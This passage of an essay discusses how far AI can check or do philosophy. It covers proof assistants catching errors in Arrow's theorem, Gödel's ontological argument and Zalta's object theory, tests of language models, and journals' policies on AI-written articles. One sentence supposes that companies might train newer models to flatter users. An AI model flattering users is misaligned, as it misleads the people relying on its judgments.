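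No percentage can therefore stand for "settled", but a survey can still be evidence that a claim isn't settled. As a rough guide, if more than about one specialist in twenty rejects the claim, its defenders should explain who the dissenters are and what they have misunderstood. If they can't, "majority view" is the better description. The rule does not apply to proved claims. If a tenth of philosophers told a survey that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency, the result would reflect how well they had been taught and would not weaken Gödel's proof.

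## Giving these checks to an AI: what it can do and who can judge the result

Applying the six checks to a single case takes days of reading, and philosophers publish far more than anyone could examine this way. Computers can already do part of the work, and they are most reliable at checking proofs, if someone has stated the claim in a formal language. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, can attempt all six checks, but it is often hard to tell how well they have done.

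### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In 2009 Tobias Nipkow published versions of two proofs of Arrow's theorem that he had checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, and reported gaps he had found in the literature. A human reader can supply a missing assumption without noticing, but Isabelle would have rejected the version of the theorem that Blau later corrected, at the step that needs an option ranked between two others.

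In the same year Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer for part of the proof itself. They first showed that if any rule met Arrow's conditions for more voters or options, some rule would also meet them for two voters and three options. Without ties, a voter can rank three options in 6 ways, so two voters have 36 possible pairs of rankings, and a rule assigns one of 6 group rankings to each pair. That gives 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 300 billion years. Tang and Lin instead wrote the conditions as logical constraints, and a program showed that no rule satisfies them all.

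A program can check Arrow's theorem for two voters and three options because the theorem's conditions exclude most rules at once. Given independence and weak Pareto, a rule has a choice about a pair of options only when the voters disagree about that pair. They can disagree in two ways, and the rule can settle each disagreement in two ways, so there are four possibilities for each pair and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the three pairs. Of these, 62 produce a cycle for some combination of rankings, and the other two make one of the voters a dictator. Tang and Lin treated Sen's theorem about liberty similarly, and they also discovered a new theorem with their program's help.

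Programs have also found mistakes that people had missed. In notes from 1970, Gödel tried to prove that God exists from axioms about "positive" properties. Two of his axioms are that either a property or its negation is positive, but never both, and that whatever a positive property entails is positive too. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the axioms to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs by itself, and it derived a contradiction. In 2016 they published an explanation, which goes roughly like this:

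1. Something could have any given positive property. If nothing could have it, it would trivially entail its own negation, so both would be positive.
2. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails every property the thing has. Being different from oneself is then an essence of everything, because an impossible property entails all others.
3. He defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing can exist necessarily.
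4. Another axiom states that necessary existence is positive, so by step 1 something could exist necessarily.

The logician Dana Scott's version of Gödel's argument, which many later writers used, avoids the contradiction by requiring that a thing's essence be a property it has. Gödel's mistake apparently went unnoticed for more than forty years, although his notes were in print for over half that time. Russell wrote to Frege about the paradox nine years after Frege published Basic Law V.

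Daniel Kirchner found a paradox in Edward Zalta's theory of objects while formalizing it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The theory distinguishes having a property from *encoding* it. Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, but he does not have that property in the way a real detective does. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not have, and consider an object that encodes only K. If it has K, it encodes a property that it lacks, which can only be K, so it lacks K. If it lacks K, it encodes a property that it lacks, so it has K. Zalta had excluded properties like K to block this known paradox. Kirchner showed that it returned when the forbidden condition was put inside a definite description, and Zalta revised the theory.

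In all these cases an expert had to write the theory in formal language. Language models can now do some of this, and can write proofs too. A model may make a mistake at any step, but if it writes its proof for a proof assistant such as Lean, the program will reject the faulty step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reports that they contain 337 results on open problems, and that the company put the average computing time at about three hours per result. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that results without them could contain errors. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz called one manuscript "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but thought people had a lot to learn from such work.

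A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement has the same meaning as the informal claim, which is the first of the six checks. Peano arithmetic proves Rosser-style formulas that look like statements of its own consistency, so a careless formalisation could seem to refute Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Premises, replies and dissenters

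Philosophers seldom start from a formal statement, or even an agreed problem. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that the profession has no list of open questions that everybody treats as important. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, writes that there are no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. He still expects them to drive much of the research, because they can formalise many published theories and search for counterexamples. He thinks decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics are the most promising fields.

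The Gettier literature would suit this use of AI. Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples has only two steps, and a language model could apply it to every published analysis of knowledge. But someone would still have to judge whether the person in each story has knowledge, as people did with Smith in Gettier's original cases.

Theorem provers can help find a bridge premise because they show exactly which assumptions a proof uses. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found that Scott's version of Gödel's argument needs a weaker logic of necessity than Gödel's readers had supposed. Provers also confirmed Jordan Howard Sobel's earlier result that Scott's axioms imply that every truth is necessary, which is a good reason to doubt those axioms. But provers can't determine whether necessary existence is a positive property, and the conclusion that God exists depends on premises like that.

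For informal premises, the evidence is harder to interpret. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini on diagrams that the philosopher David Lewis made popular. In a typical diagram, neuron A makes neuron E fire and also stops neuron B, which would otherwise have made E fire. A seems to be the cause, although E would have fired without it. Vervoort and Nikolaev report that the chatbots identified causes correctly even in cases that philosophers hotly debate. Because those cases have no agreed answer, the researchers proposed their own definition of a cause to assess the results. The chatbots may also have learned some of the verdicts from the literature.

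Listing the surviving replies is mostly searching, which ought to suit a language model. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Laas reports that Vervoort thinks models already map the existing solutions to a problem very well. But Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) warns that general chatbots may draw on odd or even imaginary sources, and introduces a tool by two philosophers that is meant to be more reliable. An invented reply can do more harm here than a missing one, because a judge may conclude that a refuted position still has defenders.

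Models are worse at standing in for dissenters. Kelly Truelove had ChatGPT read the post about the literature tool and predict the comments. According to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* (2026), the prediction did not match what philosophers wrote. This was one informal trial, and philosophers also predicted the results of the 2009 survey poorly. Researchers sometimes use models as cheap substitutes for human panels, but *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) reports that simulated philosophers vary much less in their opinions than real ones. We therefore cannot rely on a model to tell us how many epistemologists think that Smith knows. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers questions, but that is a way to study the models rather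 than philosophers.

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros propose tools that suit the last check, which is finding what remains in use. One kind would relate claims across the whole literature, as PhilPapers now relates papers. Such a tool could find a distinction like Kripke's in work by people who reject his theory of reference, but Clay and Ontiveros only propose it and do not test how well it works.

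### Judging answers that nobody can verify

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have since built a system meant to do philosophy itself. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype, Pensatura, which divides a question among many AI tasks and records the results. The record of each argument includes its premises, its conclusion and the claim that the premises support the conclusion. It can also include objections to that claim. Lean checks the arguments the system has formalised. Pensatura's first subject is AI research, including questions such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped to design its own tests. The prototype processes about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

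This design makes an argument easier to inspect but does not establish which premises are true. Clay asks philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success, so its builders do not claim to have a standard yet. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, doubts that philosophy is mainly a matter of producing answers.

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore are holding a competition for "primarily AI-generated" essays, which Daily Nous announced in *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Entrants could submit up to three essays by 31 October 2026, with a report on how they had produced them. Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers will judge the entries, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The competition will show which essays the judges like best, but judges who disagree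 about an essay's conclusion may also disagree about how good the essay is.

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers wrote marking schemes for AI-generated science papers before any scientist had seen the papers, and had other AI systems apply them. The schemes matched all 41 expert judgments on whether a paper had followed its intended direction. They missed many of the experts' other criticisms, mostly ones that required subjective evaluation, and missed the most where the experts had the most to say. Criticism that requires subjective evaluation probably makes up a larger share in philosophy.

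Other researchers have built datasets for testing models. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) constructed one by hand for *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* to test how well models understand legal philosophy and apply it in legal reasoning. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that newer and larger models are generally better at judging philosophical arguments. The result could have been otherwise, because companies might have trained the newer models to flatter users or to leave accepted ideas alone. But a test that rewards agreement with experts is a poor way to recognise a contribution that would change the experts' minds. A model that agreed with most philosophers in 1960 would have accepted, or at least not objected to, the definition of knowledge that Gettier refuted in 1963.

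Experts' standards can change too. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports a study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, who followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and had them assess anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As the participants came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned where AI fails, or they may have raised their standards to exclude it, and we cannot tell which from a study of 16 people.

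Hiding the source helps to separate these explanations. In an experiment published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues put questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to a version of GPT-3 further trained on his writing. Experts on Dennett tried to pick out his answers, and did better than chance but worse than the researchers had expected. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review, cites such work as showing that models can write texts comparable to a professional's. But a model can sound like Dennett without being right, and GPT-3 is now several generations old.

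### Whether an AI could know the answers

*Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The main difficulty it identifies is that nobody can verify the answers, but it argues that people know many things they cannot verify directly, such as that stars still exist after they have moved out of sight for ever. The essay also claims that philosophers know logical positivism is false. It argues that evolution did not select people for philosophical knowledge, so this knowledge must have come from a more general ability to reason, and an AI deliberately trained to reason well should be able to acquire it too.

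The example of positivism supports part of this argument. Ayer's criteria fail, and philosophers know this because anyone can follow Church's construction in a few lines and because both sides agreed that laws of nature are meaningful. A capable AI could well find more refutations of that kind. Choosing between rival theories that have survived attempts to refute them is a different task, and one of the essay's other examples is a disputed answer to a puzzle about probability.

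Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder" for harder questions. It is easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it, so philosophers could train AIs somewhat better than themselves, and those AIs could judge the next generation. If several lines of AIs converged on an answer, that would be evidence for it. But AIs that have learned from much the same texts may agree because of those texts. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally good philosophers, in which case the ladder need not lead to one answer.

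The essay favours a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would see which does best where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. The plan assumes that good reasoning is the same in philosophy as in those fields. Weatherson's defence of justified true belief relies on the definition's simplicity, while critics of the definition rely on intuitions about Smith. It isn't obvious that we could learn from a record of good forecasts how to weigh simplicity against those intuitions.

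In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) sets a different standard, which is whether humans would endorse the philosophy on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but writes only for himself. He sees philosophy partly as extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when we ask whether someone in a Gettier case has knowledge. AIs will have to do this constantly in a world they are changing. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of it eventually, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in the way we would endorse. His standard makes people the final authority, which seems right for a word like "knowledge". It is less immediately helpful for hard ethical questions, because we do not yet know what we would endorse, and he thinks ethics may be especially hard to evaluate.

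The computer engineer Wei Dai has long worried that AI may become powerful before it becomes good at philosophy. Forethought interviewed him about whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Results so far fit his worry, since OpenAI's model has produced hundreds of mathematical results and Strohmaier knows of no well-documented philosophical one. This difference may partly reflect what companies have trained their systems to do, and Strohmaier notes that nobody has specialised them for original philosophy.

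In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that almost nobody was studying how philosophers reason well, or how to make AIs good at it. One reader replied that people go wrong in long chains of abstract reasoning without regular feedback from reality, and that building a company would teach him more about philosophy than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and whether anyone had done it successfully. The reader said it had made him less confused about his own values and decisions. That is a reasonable claim about practical wisdom, but it is hard to see how running a company would help anyone solve the liar paradox.

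### Whether journals should publish AI-written philosophy

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis and worked like "a heavy-handed supervisor" with a doctoral student. He also narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited the text and corrected errors. He is listed as the article's only author, and Claude is mentioned in the acknowledgments. The case shows that a model can draft publishable philosophy under close supervision, but Goldstein did most of the judging.

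Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The journal began its policy with the purposes of journals rather than a claim that such work is bad. It stated that journals both spread knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent.

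Schwitzgebel has a different objection, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He argues that readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. Expert authorship is some evidence of this, even if a model could have produced exactly the same words. He adds that an expert who approves a finished text thinks less hard about each word than one who writes it.

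The philosopher Dale Miller replied that this is a good reason to prefer a human's unpublished draft, but that acceptance by a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence that the author's identity hardly matters. Another reader answered that authors have usually thought about their subject much longer than referees, so their judgment still counts. Schwitzgebel's objection is weakest where checking is easy, as with a formal proof. Yet *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar unease in mathematics, where readers of an AI-generated paper can no longer presume that somebody engaged with the problem. It adds that a person may still have studied and understood such a paper deeply, as Goldstein presumably did with his.

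A ban is also hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but objects that editors must rely on pledges and guesswork without a public method of verification. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, but the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts.

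Editors of nine journals, including *Mind* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, plan to discuss a common response at a conference in New York in April 2027. In comments on Justin Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026), Kenny Easwaran, one of the competition's judges, questioned whether such a large and diverse profession could or should coordinate, and another reader doubted that philosophers would agree on a response.
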